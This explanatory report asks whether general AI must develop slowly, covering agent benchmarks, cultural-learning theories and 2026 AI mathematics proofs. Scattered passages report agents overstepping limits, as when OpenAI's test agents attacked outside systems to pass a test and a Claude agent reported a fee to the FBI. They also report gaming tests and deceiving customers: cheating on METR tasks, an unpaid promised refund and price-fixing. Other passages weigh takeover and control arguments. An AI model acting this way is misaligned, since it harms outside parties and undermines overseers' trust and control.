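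Simulated businesses test the same ability in a more natural setting. In *Vending-Bench*, built by Backlund and Petersson (2025) of Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each task is easy, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens, and the hard part is doing them sensibly for that long. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started with $500 and finished with about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried finished with about $840. But every model failed in some runs. In one, Claude wrongly believed that a delivery had arrived, tried to close the business, and reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

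Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between such collapses and the agent running out of room for its record of past events. The models misread a situation and then built on the mistake. Later models did this less. In a revised version of the simulation in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average over a simulated year.

*The Hot Mess of AI*, by Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), asks a question that bears directly on the runaway argument. When a capable model fails, is it steadily pursuing the wrong goal, or is it just behaving erratically? The study runs a model many times on the same task and splits its average error into two parts:

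error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter from run to run. If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, all from variance. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1.

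Hägele and colleagues found that, across the tasks and models they tested, failures became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or acted. Bigger models were not reliably more coherent, and in several settings they were less so. The researchers therefore expect future AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it steadily pursues a goal that nobody intended. The study is some of the best evidence for sceptics of an AI takeover, which would require the long, consistent effort that seems to be hardest for these models.

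There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this measure of incoherence. First, it is a share of the error, so it can rise simply because a model makes fewer systematic mistakes. The remaining failures would then be rarer and more erratic, which is not evidence that the model is worse at completing a long plan when it does not fail. Second, the measure compares separate runs. A model that cheated deliberately in half its runs and worked honestly in the other half would look erratic, even if every cheating run followed a careful plan from beginning to end. In a system with millions of users, a plan that appears in only a small fraction of runs could still do a lot of harm.

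### Can AI judge what is worth doing?

Time horizons measure whether an agent can reach a goal that people have chosen. Choosing good goals is harder to test because nobody can write a program to score the choice, and it may take months to find out whether a research idea was good. Training agents to choose well is also harder, because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check each result quickly. The need for quick checks helps explain why models have improved so much at programming and mathematics.

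METR has started to use people as judges instead. For its November update, it asked models to design new tests of AI ability and had its own researchers score the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true if a design can be competent without being one METR would want to use. In that case, the models are quickly getting better at producing respectable proposals but are still some way from choosing a research group's questions.

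In another of METR's tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a similar set of conceptual arguments in September, when it evaluated whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research (METR, 2026). Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. People disagree about which argument is better, and a model trained to please them might learn to sound convincing.

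A test based on a public competition shows more clearly where AI agents run short of good ideas. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 improvements have cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models the highly tuned code and up to $10,000 each to improve it. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made it about 1 and 1.5 per cent faster, respectively. People had needed about 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent, which METR very roughly estimates cost $2,500, and most of that time went on ideas that failed.

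The competition's maintainer thought that about 70 per cent of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many were not very original. By contrast, Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up on Anthropic's untuned code. When plenty of known improvements remain, an agent can apply them one after another. Once people have used those up, progress depends on having new ideas and guessing which ones deserve an expensive experiment. Newer models have come out since METR ran this test, so the gap may have narrowed.

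Anthropic has tested a more everyday form of judgement, deciding what to do next, by comparing the steps that human researchers took in 129 research sessions with the steps that Claude proposed. Claude's step was better 51 per cent of the time at first, and 64 per cent of the time with later progress. Anthropic picked sessions in which the researcher had gone astray, and it is much easier to beat someone at the moment of a mistake than on an average day, so these figures don't show that Claude has overtaken Anthropic's researchers. With only 129 sessions, chance alone could also move each percentage by eight or nine points. The improvement is more interesting than either figure, because the selection favoured Claude both times.

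Even so, a researcher who is stuck, or heading in a bad direction without noticing, could use an assistant that suggests a better step in most such cases. To know whether Claude should make the decisions itself, Anthropic would have to run the same comparison on sessions that went well and count how often Claude would have led the researcher away from a good idea.

Anthropic's agents had more freedom in the experiment on supervising stronger models, where they far outscored two human researchers. They evidently had some judgement about which approaches looked promising, but they could try many and see the score each time, so a bad guess set them back very little. People had already chosen the problem and the measure of success, and nobody could score those choices this way. Anthropic says much the same about its engineering work, where people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the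 method.

### Choosing the means without choosing the goal

The difficulty of building agents that set their own goals protects people only if agents also use acceptable methods to reach the goals they are given. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked outside systems to pass a test. People had given them the goal of passing but had not asked them to attack anyone. According to the National Law Review, the agents knew that they should not cheat.

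The agents therefore set an intermediate goal that their makers would have forbidden in order to serve a goal their makers had chosen. The slow-path argument treats flexible goal-setting as a single ability that is hard to engineer. The incident shows that the agents already have part of this ability, since they could adopt a new subgoal when the expected route seemed blocked. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the underlying tendency as putting good scores ahead of what the designers want. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tasks is a smaller example of the same pattern.

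A milder example came from the simulated vending business, where Andon Labs told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model managed its stock well, but it also promised a customer a refund that it never paid and agreed prices with competing machines. It is reasonable to blame the instruction, which practically invited such behaviour, but real managers also say careless things like this and expect their staff to know what they don't mean.

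None of this requires a lasting goal. The July agents were, loosely speaking, trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they had any further use for the systems they attacked. An agent whose only goal is to pass a test has little reason to keep resisting people once the test is over. The incident is therefore poor evidence that AI systems will develop goals of their own, but it is strong evidence against relying on the absence of such goals for safety.

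Forbidden shortcuts are a more serious problem on longer tasks. In ten minutes, an agent has few opportunities to take one, and a person can read everything it did. Over several weeks, it makes thousands of choices that nobody reviews, and it may meet many obstacles that a forbidden shortcut would remove. Unless training makes agents reliably reject such shortcuts, the persistence that makes them useful on long projects will also make their shortcuts harder to catch and stop.

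## Why might general intelligence have to grow slowly, through culture and teaching?

Today's agents got most of their skill from human writing. Supporters of the slow path take this as a sign that a mind becomes generally capable by growing up among other minds and learning from them. If a machine has to develop in the same way, and teaching takes a long time, it is unlikely to quickly surpass its teachers.

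### Turing's child machine

In the paper that introduced the Turing test, Turing (1950) asked how anyone could write a program that converses like an adult. He guessed that it would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. At his own pace of about a thousand digits a day, sixty people might write it in fifty years if they discarded nothing, so he wanted a quicker method.

Turing reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult's. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages, and would therefore be fairly easy to program. He assumed, as a first approximation, that the amount of work needed to educate the machine would be "much the same as for the human child".

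Nobody would get the child machine right on the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it.

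Rewards and punishments could do only part of the teaching, since each one conveys very little information. Turing imagined a child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, and who would be hit many times before learning it. A machine would also need to understand instructions in some language. Developers now do something similar, training a model on text first and using rewards afterwards.

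Both sides of the later debate can find support in Turing. He made education central, but he chose it as a shortcut. He was also estimating the amount of work, not how long it would take. The parts of a 1950 computer already ran about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, so a machine might finish the same education much sooner than a child, unless it had to wait for a human teacher at every step. Good's later plan to educate a baby Newton was very similar to Turing's.

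Turing compared runaway thinking to a chain reaction in an atomic pile. In a small pile, the disturbance from an incoming neutron dies away, but in a large enough one it grows until it destroys the pile. He suggested that most human minds are like the small pile and produce, on average, less than one new idea for each idea they receive, while a few respond to an idea with a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could do that too, and left the question open.

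### How people learn to think from one another

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who died in 1934, gave a detailed account of how teaching might form a mind. In *Internalization of Higher Psychological Functions*, an essay in the English collection *Mind in Society*, Vygotsky (1978) describes how a baby learns to point. The baby reaches for something too far away, and its fingers make grasping movements in the air. Its mother takes this as a request and hands over the object. The movement now means something to her, although the baby was only trying to grab. Later the baby notices the movement's effect on other people and begins to direct it at them. The movement becomes simpler, because it no longer has to work as a grasp, and turns into pointing.

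Vygotsky believed that every function in a child's cultural development appears twice, first between people and then within the child. He applied this to voluntary attention, logical memory and the formation of concepts. The inner version develops only after a long series of changes, and many functions never move inward. Adults still use outside aids, such as a knot tied as a reminder.

This idea is influential, but its experimental support is thin. In their introduction to Vygotsky's *Mind in Society*, his editors concede that he presented almost no raw data and that many of his studies were closer to demonstrations or pilot studies than to conventional experiments. Vygotsky wrote that researchers knew only the barest outline of how people internalize abilities.

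Tomasello has better evidence, from comparing children with apes. According to *Trust and Cooperation*, his group gave similar tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. Apes and children performed much the same on problems about space, objects and causes, but differed dramatically in social understanding and cooperation. Tomasello attributes the difference to shared intentionality, the ability to pursue a goal together and to know that one is doing so. *Meaning as mentalization* illustrates this by contrasting two people walking together with two people who happen to be heading for the same place.

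A child who understands that an adult is trying to show it something can learn from instruction as well as by watching. Each generation can then pass on what it inherited along with its own improvements. Vygotsky thought that pointing first gets its meaning from the mother's response, whereas Tomasello thinks that infants can communicate by pointing because they already have some capacity to share intentions. Critics doubt that this capacity separates people from apes as sharply as Tomasello suggests. De Saint-Laurent (2015), in *(No) Empathy for the Monkey?*, argues that he understates the social skills of other apes.

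The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that careful copying lets populations accumulate knowledge across generations. As Bakshi (2026) notes in *What General Intelligence Requires*, he describes small, isolated groups that lost technologies their ancestors had. This happened after something disrupted the social networks that passed on complex skills. If only a few people know how to build a good boat and they die without training anyone, the group may have to manage without one. The survivors were presumably no less clever than their grandparents, but they had fewer people to learn from.

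Henrich's cases suggest that individual cleverness and a society's abilities can change independently. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) makes the same distinction in assessing the risk from AI. It uses "intelligence" for an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne" for the more general ability to solve problems, for example with technology.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that people learn some of their thinking skills from others, much as they learn to read. On this view, culture supplies some of the mental processes people think with, as well as the things they think about.

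The disagreement between Tomasello and Heyes could matter for AI. If people can absorb culture only because they are born with a special capacity to share intentions, engineers may have to work out how to build that capacity before teaching a machine can achieve much. If people instead pick up many of their learning skills from culture, a machine might pick them up too.

### Chollet's argument that no mind bootstraps itself

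In a 2017 essay, François Chollet used this view of human intelligence to argue against the intelligence explosion. He wrote that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics, science and the internet. A person of great potential born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read, so even a very good brain would have had little knowledge to build on.

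Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* quotes the central step of Chollet's essay. Chollet claims that a single human brain cannot, on its own, design an intelligence greater than itself, because billions of people have lived and none has done so. If superhuman AI comes, he expects civilisation as a whole to have built it over a very long time. He concludes that such an AI, like a single person, could not build something greater than itself, and that it would become another tool with which civilisation slowly improves itself.

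The argument is stronger against the old picture of a single program rewriting itself in isolation than against what AI companies now do. Anthropic's models work alongside its engineers, using the company's code and chips and much published research, so they are already part of the civilisation that Chollet describes. The failure of lone individuals to design a greater mind is poor evidence about what thousands of AI agents could do with those resources.

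Yudkowsky responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. He agreed that any mind needs some experience before it can solve a particular kind of problem, but argued that this doesn't mean it needs three decades of experience instead of three days. Chollet had shown that minds depend on their surroundings, but not how long they take to learn from them.

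Chollet also pointed to feral children, who grow up without human company and cannot later acquire language, although he admitted that the evidence was scarce. Yudkowsky compared them with people who lack visual input in childhood. The part of the brain that handles vision then develops badly, but that doesn't make it a blank slate that learns everything from outside. Light was always present, so evolution could produce a brain that relied on it, and the brain could have evolved to rely on human company in the same way. Feral children therefore suggest that a human brain needs company to develop properly, but they don't show how much of an adult's intelligence comes from that company.

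Yudkowsky also doubted that large groups are as clever as their size would lead us to expect. Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of people who chose their chess moves together on an online forum, led by four chess masters. One game is weak evidence, and a single player can hold a whole chess position in mind, whereas nobody knows everything that goes into building an aircraft. But the example shows that adding people is an inefficient way of adding intelligence.

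More recently, Chollet started a research lab, Ndea. According to The Decoder, the lab is trying to build AI that discovers new abstractions as it solves problems and stores them in a library to reuse later. This would be something like cumulative culture inside one system. The library could grow as fast as the system solved problems, even without human teaching.

### Proposals to raise AI socially

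Chollet used culture to argue against an intelligence explosion, but other researchers have used it as a guide to building better AI. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) is mainly about where new data will come from. A model trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped start quantum physics, could not have predicted the result. To go beyond human knowledge, AI has to produce new data of its own.

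A single agent that learns by trial and error in a small, unchanging world finds a behaviour that works and repeats it, so its learning stagnates. A model trained naively on its own output gradually loses the rarer cases. Other agents help prevent stagnation by changing the world that each agent has to deal with. AlphaStar, an AI system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, came to rival champion players after training against several separate pools of opponents, each of which made it learn particular strategies.

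Competition eventually stops producing anything new, at least in two-player contests where one side's gain is the other's loss. Skilled players end up with a small set of strategies that beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Imitation spreads only what somebody already knows. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest combining competition with cooperation, social learning, specialisation and language, in the hope of producing "compounding innovation", in which each discovery creates opportunities for more. No AI system had achieved this when they wrote. The Claude agents that shared results while working on Anthropic's safety problem may have come a little closer.

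This proposal is about making AI more capable, and Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues don't argue that the social path would be slow. They point out that language let human groups change their behaviour faster than natural selection could change their genes. Agents that exchange messages in seconds might adapt faster still.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), Google researchers Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas expect such an explosion to be social from the start. They argue that previous leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand their effect on the wider economy, but the accounting system could do things that the scribe could not.

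They think something similar happens inside individual AI models. When reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 work on hard problems, their chains of thought resemble a discussion in which several people question and check one another. The researchers encouraged these exchanges in experiments and concluded that the exchanges help explain the models' accuracy. Agents can also make copies of themselves, give the copies subtasks and combine the results. A human organisation needs months or years to recruit and train that many new members.

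Evans and colleagues therefore expect intelligence to grow "like a city", with billions of people and even more AI agents. They criticise policies designed to prevent a single runaway mind, which may never exist, and want institutions in which people and AI systems keep one another in check. Their account gives good reason to doubt that one machine will leave everyone else behind, but not to expect slow progress overall. A fast-growing society of agents could be as hard to control as a single machine.

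In a July 2026 paper, Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, lists taking part in culture as one of 23 requirements for general intelligence. Bakshi distinguishes the products of culture from the process that makes them. A model trained on court judgments has access to what judges decided, but it has never settled a dispute, written an opinion that later courts cited, or helped develop a legal doctrine. Bakshi wrote that no deployed system took part in culture in this sense as of early 2026.

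Bakshi admits that humans are the only known example of general intelligence, and calls the claim that an AI must take part in the process "harder to establish" than the claim that it needs the products. Software may already be a partial counterexample to the idea that taking part must be slow. Claude writes most of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, reviewers reject or change some of it, and engineers and later models build on the rest. Bakshi could answer that people still set the standards. But if AI can begin to meet the requirement this quickly, the requirement is a weak reason to expect slow progress.

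Bakshi also expects general intelligence to take a long time because the 23 requirements are supposed to be independent, so no single breakthrough could satisfy all of them. Even if they are, researchers could work on them at the same time, and a company with a very large automated workforce could put a separate team on each.

### Zilberman's staged socialisation

Zilberman (2026), in *AGI imagined*, applies the idea of upbringing to safety. Zilberman, of Bar-Ilan University in Israel, thinks that rules and outside supervision are not enough to align an AI with human values. It should also absorb norms gradually, as a child does, through relationships with people and institutions. The plan has four stages, each with more autonomy than the last:

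| What the AI learns | What people allow it to do |
|---|---|
| To imitate social behaviour | Respond to people and adjust to their corrections |
| To interpret what others expect | Suggest actions, but not carry them out |
| To follow the norms of an organisation | Act within a defined role |
| To follow the norms of society at large | Act on its own in many settings |

People would expand or suspend the AI's authority based on its record. The AI would have to justify its actions in terms people can understand. Some actions would go into a queue, where the public or the people in charge could delay them if they found the justification unacceptable.

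Zilberman cites an experiment by Rong and Kleiman-Weiner as evidence that a machine can keep a norm once its teacher has gone. A teacher rewarded simulated agents for good behaviour during a period of socialisation. When the rewards stopped, ordinary agents quickly lost the behaviour, but agents that had learned to reproduce the teacher's rewards internally continued to behave well, even in new settings. The experiment tested only one value at a time, so it does not show what such an agent would do when two values conflicted. Zilberman also draws on research into how children develop a conscience, and concludes that early moral training improves the odds of good behaviour without guaranteeing it.

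This plan is gradual because people choose to make it so. A company could give an AI the freedom of the last stage while its understanding was still at the first, and Zilberman warns that an AI that imitates social behaviour well may look mature long before it is. Competition between companies would make it more tempting to grant that freedom early.

Habit could also weaken the plan. Zilberman expects people to see AI as less risky as they get used to it, provided that nothing goes badly wrong, and this would make them willing to grant it more autonomy. They might then expand an AI's authority because they had stopped worrying about it, even though its record alone would not justify the change.

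### From culture to control

The full slow-path argument has to get from facts about human culture to a conclusion about the control of machines. Laid out in order, its steps have very uneven support:

| Step | Argued or assumed? |
|---|---|
| People's general intelligence depends on culture. | Argued, with good evidence, though researchers disagree about how much is inborn |
| A machine's general intelligence would depend on culture too. | Argued by Chollet and Bakshi, mainly from the human case |
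| The machine would have to take part in culture, beyond learning from its products. | Argued by Bakshi, with reservations |
| Taking part would take a long time. | Mostly assumed |
| A machine that develops slowly is less likely to escape control. | Mostly assumed, though Zilberman argues for granting autonomy slowly |

The fourth step is the weakest because culture may be slow for reasons specific to people. Vygotsky described a long series of developmental changes in children, and he had no reason to ask how long those changes would take in anything else. Whether AI systems would face the same delays depends on how they learn.

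People needed thousands of years to accumulate what they know because they had to discover it, and learning something is usually much quicker than discovering it. A student can master in a few years mathematics that took centuries to work out. The long history of human culture therefore doesn't show that general intelligence has to grow slowly, and teaching is a reason to expect a machine to catch up with people fairly quickly. The need for culture could still slow the machine down after that, when nobody can teach it the next discovery. Its progress would then depend on how fast research gets harder, which the growth models already try to estimate, and the cultural argument adds little to them.

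Turing noticed a problem with the fifth step. He wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it, while still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. A slow education would give teachers more chances to catch bad behaviour, but it would not by itself show them whether a well-behaved pupil had learned the right lesson or a different one that happened to produce the same behaviour.

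Culture might also help people keep control without slowing AI down. An AI whose abilities depend on power stations, laboratories and suppliers that people run has a reason not to destroy them, and people can threaten to cut off its access. Chollet made a related point when he called software one cog in a larger process. Yudkowsky replied that an AI clever enough to design its own proteins could build its own biological machinery, and would then need little from the human economy. Until an AI can do something like that, its dependence on people makes a takeover harder, though less so as companies hand more of the work of running power stations, laboratories and supply chains to AI.

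## Do the limits on human learning apply to AI?

The slow-path argument assumes that machines will need a long education in a culture because people did. Machines will face the same delay if it comes from knowledge itself, but they may not if it comes from human bodies and lives.

### What makes culture slow in people

In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) simulated how brains and culture might have evolved together. They assumed that bigger brains need more food, are harder to give birth to and take longer to develop, but can hold more useful knowledge, which helps an animal survive and have offspring. Each simulated individual has a brain of size b and an amount of knowledge a, which can never exceed b.

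The simulation starts with 50 groups of 10 individuals who know nothing. Each individual learns by trial and error or copies a parent, and some later copy more knowledgeable adults in their group. They may then move to another group. Individuals are more likely to survive if they know more, but a larger brain raises their risk of death. Survivors have offspring, so brain size and the tendency to copy can evolve.

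In a simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, knowledge accumulated over the generations only under narrow conditions. They counted culture as cumulative if an individual learning alone had less than a one in a thousand chance of reaching the group's average level of knowledge. Accurate copying mattered most. When the simulation began with individuals who learned only for themselves, copying had to be nearly perfect before culture became cumulative. Copying was also the better strategy only after individuals learning for themselves had made enough discoveries.

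Once culture took off, more knowledge favoured bigger brains and better copying, which let still more knowledge accumulate. Childbirth eventually limits brain size, but Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that knowledge can then keep growing through specialisation, schooling and a longer youth.

Several of the things that slow this process in people apply to AI only weakly, or not at all:

| What slows people down | How far it applies to AI |
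|---|---|
| Brains are costly and can grow only so large | Developers can build bigger models as long as they can pay for chips and power |
| People die and take with them any skills they haven't passed on | A company can keep a model's file indefinitely |
| Speech and demonstration carry little at a time, and learners miss some of it | Copying the file transfers every learned skill exactly |
| Teachers train a few learners at a time, each from the beginning | A company trains a model once and can then run thousands of copies |

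Exact copying is probably AI's biggest advantage, since accurate copying mattered most in the simulation. But copying the file transfers skills only between copies of the same model. Developers usually train a new base model from scratch, so it gets much of its predecessor's knowledge as a student would, through text, code and examples. Agents that work together also communicate mostly in writing, and can pass on their mistakes.

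Developers can also train AI on far more text than any person could read. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 2.6 billion words in 60 years. Developers train leading models on trillions of words in a few months.

Language models need so much text partly because AI learns less than a person does from each example. AlphaStar started by imitating human games of StarCraft II, then played the equivalent of about 60,000 years of practice games. A person who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have had about 23 years of practice. Needing so many examples matters little when a computer can produce them itself, but a great deal for skills that leave few records, such as psychotherapy or negotiations behind closed doors. People also keep learning as they work, whereas developers usually stop changing a model's parameters before customers use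 it.

### Does AI need to learn from others at all?

The cultural brain model prompted a debate among AI forecasters. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that evolution favoured social learning because of limits that AI doesn't have, namely short lives and the heavy demands that big brains place on the body.

Suppose that each discovery takes one unit of learning, and that the resources a brain needs rise with the square of the learning it does. One brain that made 100 discoveries would need 10,000 units of resources, while a hundred brains that made one discovery each would need only 100 in total. If each of the hundred used two more units of learning to pick up the others' discoveries, it would need 9 units of resources and the group would need 900, still far less than the single brain. But if resources rose only in proportion to learning, the single brain would also need 100, and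 a group would have no advantage. Shah thought that AI was closer to this second case.

The assumption about cost is doubtful because a bigger model usually needs more training data too, so training costs rise faster than model size. Shah also conceded that learning from people can bring AI only to roughly human level, and that it would have to make its own discoveries to go further.

Others in the debate drew opposite forecasts from the same evolutionary story. Some argued that because human culture took off quickly by evolutionary standards, AI might also leap ahead once developers find the right mix of individual learning and copying. Sceptics replied that the human leap came from acquiring cumulative culture in the first place, which can happen only once. They expected an AI that accumulated knowledge slightly faster than people do to join the human economy as a very good colleague rather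 than found a rival civilisation. That is reasonable for an AI that is only slightly faster, but people sleep, age, forget and can't run copies of themselves, and a system without those limits could be much faster.

### Knowledge without the learning that produced it

Comparing AI with a human learner may be a mistake. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that people wrongly treat large models as intelligent agents in the making. They compare the models to writing, print and library catalogues, which let people use what others have found out, and to markets, which summarise a lot of information in a price. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly consulting thousands of earlier applicants.

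Farrell and colleagues, like Bakshi, distinguish these results from the process that produced them, in which people dealt with the world, formed beliefs about it and revised them. They conclude that "without innovation, there would be no point to imitation". This fits the simulations, where copiers did badly when nobody around them had discovered anything.

In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) tested models and children on discovering new tools and unfamiliar patterns of cause and effect. They concluded that machines may need more than large amounts of text and images to innovate as children do. The models they tested are now several generations old. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) gives a statistical reason to doubt that models can innovate well. Developers train a model to do well on average, which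 means accepting worse results in rare situations to get better results in common ones. A model should therefore be weakest on anything new, and it may give no sign that its answers are unreliable.

This is a good description of how models got most of their knowledge, but it is less convincing as a forecast because developers no longer rely on imitation alone. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for reaching a correct answer by a method nobody has written down. Farrell and colleagues themselves suggest models could find connections between fields that no single person has noticed. They also accept that an artificial system might one day learn about the world for itself, though in 2025 they thought all existing systems were very far from doing so.

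### Where imitation runs out

The essay *Limits to Learning* compares ways of learning to the gears of a car. Evolution is the slowest, an individual's trial and error is faster, and imitating others is the fastest. A learner with nothing left to imitate has to go back to trial and error. On this argument, AI could quickly learn everything people know and then slow sharply.

The Romans were presumably as bright as we are, yet Europeans used Roman numerals for over a thousand years before getting a better system, with zero and place value, from Arabic texts. The essay includes a thought experiment in which readers choose between an IQ of 200 and early access to all the research papers of the next fifty years. Most people who want to make discoveries should probably take the papers.

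Games were the first clear case of AI going beyond human knowledge. An untrained program that played a grandmaster would lose every game, so it would never get a reward to learn from. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues explain that playing against itself solves this problem, because the program always faces an opponent of about its own strength, which gets slightly harder to beat each time the program improves. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way, and in days it surpassed what people had learned over centuries.

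*Limits to Learning* warns against generalising from Go. A program can play huge numbers of games because people invented the rules and a computer can apply them perfectly. Nobody can simulate the rest of the world so well. The paper is right about Go, but that doesn't mean all trial and error is slow. It is slow for people largely because each trial takes up a person's time, and it may be slow in other fields because nature takes time to respond. AI does much more to remove the need for a person's time than to shorten the wait for nature.

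### The 2026 mathematics results

Mathematics is a harder test than Go, because no opponent supplies a series of easier challenges leading up to a famous unsolved problem. One such problem concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For some 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether the equations could predict infinite speed in a three-dimensional flow that began smoothly. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

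On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that a fluid's flow can break down. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and shrinking as it speeds up, until the fluid's speed becomes infinite while its total energy stays finite.

OpenAI had begun only a week earlier. It set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones, using a new, unreleased model. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. About 100 of them spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without friction, and proved that they can break down with no outside force.

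OpenAI's researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was within reach. They moved agents from the other problems, gave them the Euler result, and encouraged different groups to try different approaches. Later they used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to share each group's most useful insights with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. A second model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

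The agents that solved the problem sent one another 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. In their estimate of an automated workforce, Chan and colleagues counted 500,000 tokens as a researcher's working day. At that rate, the agents' output equals very roughly a thousand years of one person's work. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, the company said a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort.

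The agents still relied on trial and error, but they did an enormous amount of it in less than four days. A single agent working at the same pace would have needed about a century, which is a good reason to use a group even if Shah is right that one large model costs no more. Sharing results also mattered, as it does in human research, but the cycle of trying, comparing findings and trying again took hours instead of years.

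Two and a half months later, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean code. Independent groups confirmed the proof within a day. According to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge pointed the project toward a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

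Few people had expected this so soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof arriving in 2050. In March, Tao said mathematicians prized the problem partly because they were fairly sure a proof would need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

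It is still unclear whether Claude supplied either. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* describes an earlier OpenAI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. That proof combined many familiar ideas. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said that people had toyed with these ideas but perhaps lacked the courage or foresight to put them together. Farrell and colleagues thought models might combine ideas in much this way. But Keating's first impression of the Riemann proof was that it used completely different ingredients.

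Mathematicians also want to know why a statement is true, and they build general theories to explain it. They may need months or years to find out whether the Riemann proof contains such a theory. Until then, they know the proof is correct but don't understand it, so they can't teach its ideas or build on them. Even so, AI can already go beyond human knowledge, at least in mathematics.

### How much human work lay behind the proofs

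The Navier–Stokes proof caused a bitter dispute about credit. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa came up with the idea of using a smooth outside force to make the equations break down, and spent years developing it. Most of their colleagues preferred to study a fluid with no outside force, according to Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem*, although the official rules allow a force in two of the four versions of the problem.

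Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, had taken up the idea with a lot of help from language models. By 15 August they had a proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. Buckmaster had been putting drafts of the work into Codex.

OpenAI started its own effort on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. It later realised the rumour was related to Alpöge and Buckmaster. Buckmaster says OpenAI then adopted the pair's approach, and he wants an independent investigation. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, called the allegations "false and inflammatory". OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. It thinks it unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

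The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. Bubeck said that OpenAI's Euler proof used a totally different method, but Scientific American reported that its Navier–Stokes proof used one similar to Alpöge and Buckmaster's. That similarity doesn't prove copying, since OpenAI assigned agents to all four official versions of the problem, including the two that allow a force, and the agents could read published research. Even if no data leaked, though, the rumour must have helped OpenAI. It exaggerated what the pair had done, but it gave OpenAI reason to think that a problem people had failed to solve for 90 years might now be solvable, which is valuable to know before spending millions of dollars on it.

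The pair also used AI, and in November they published a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. People may also have been closer to settling the Riemann hypothesis than most mathematicians knew. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement, and they are still checking it.

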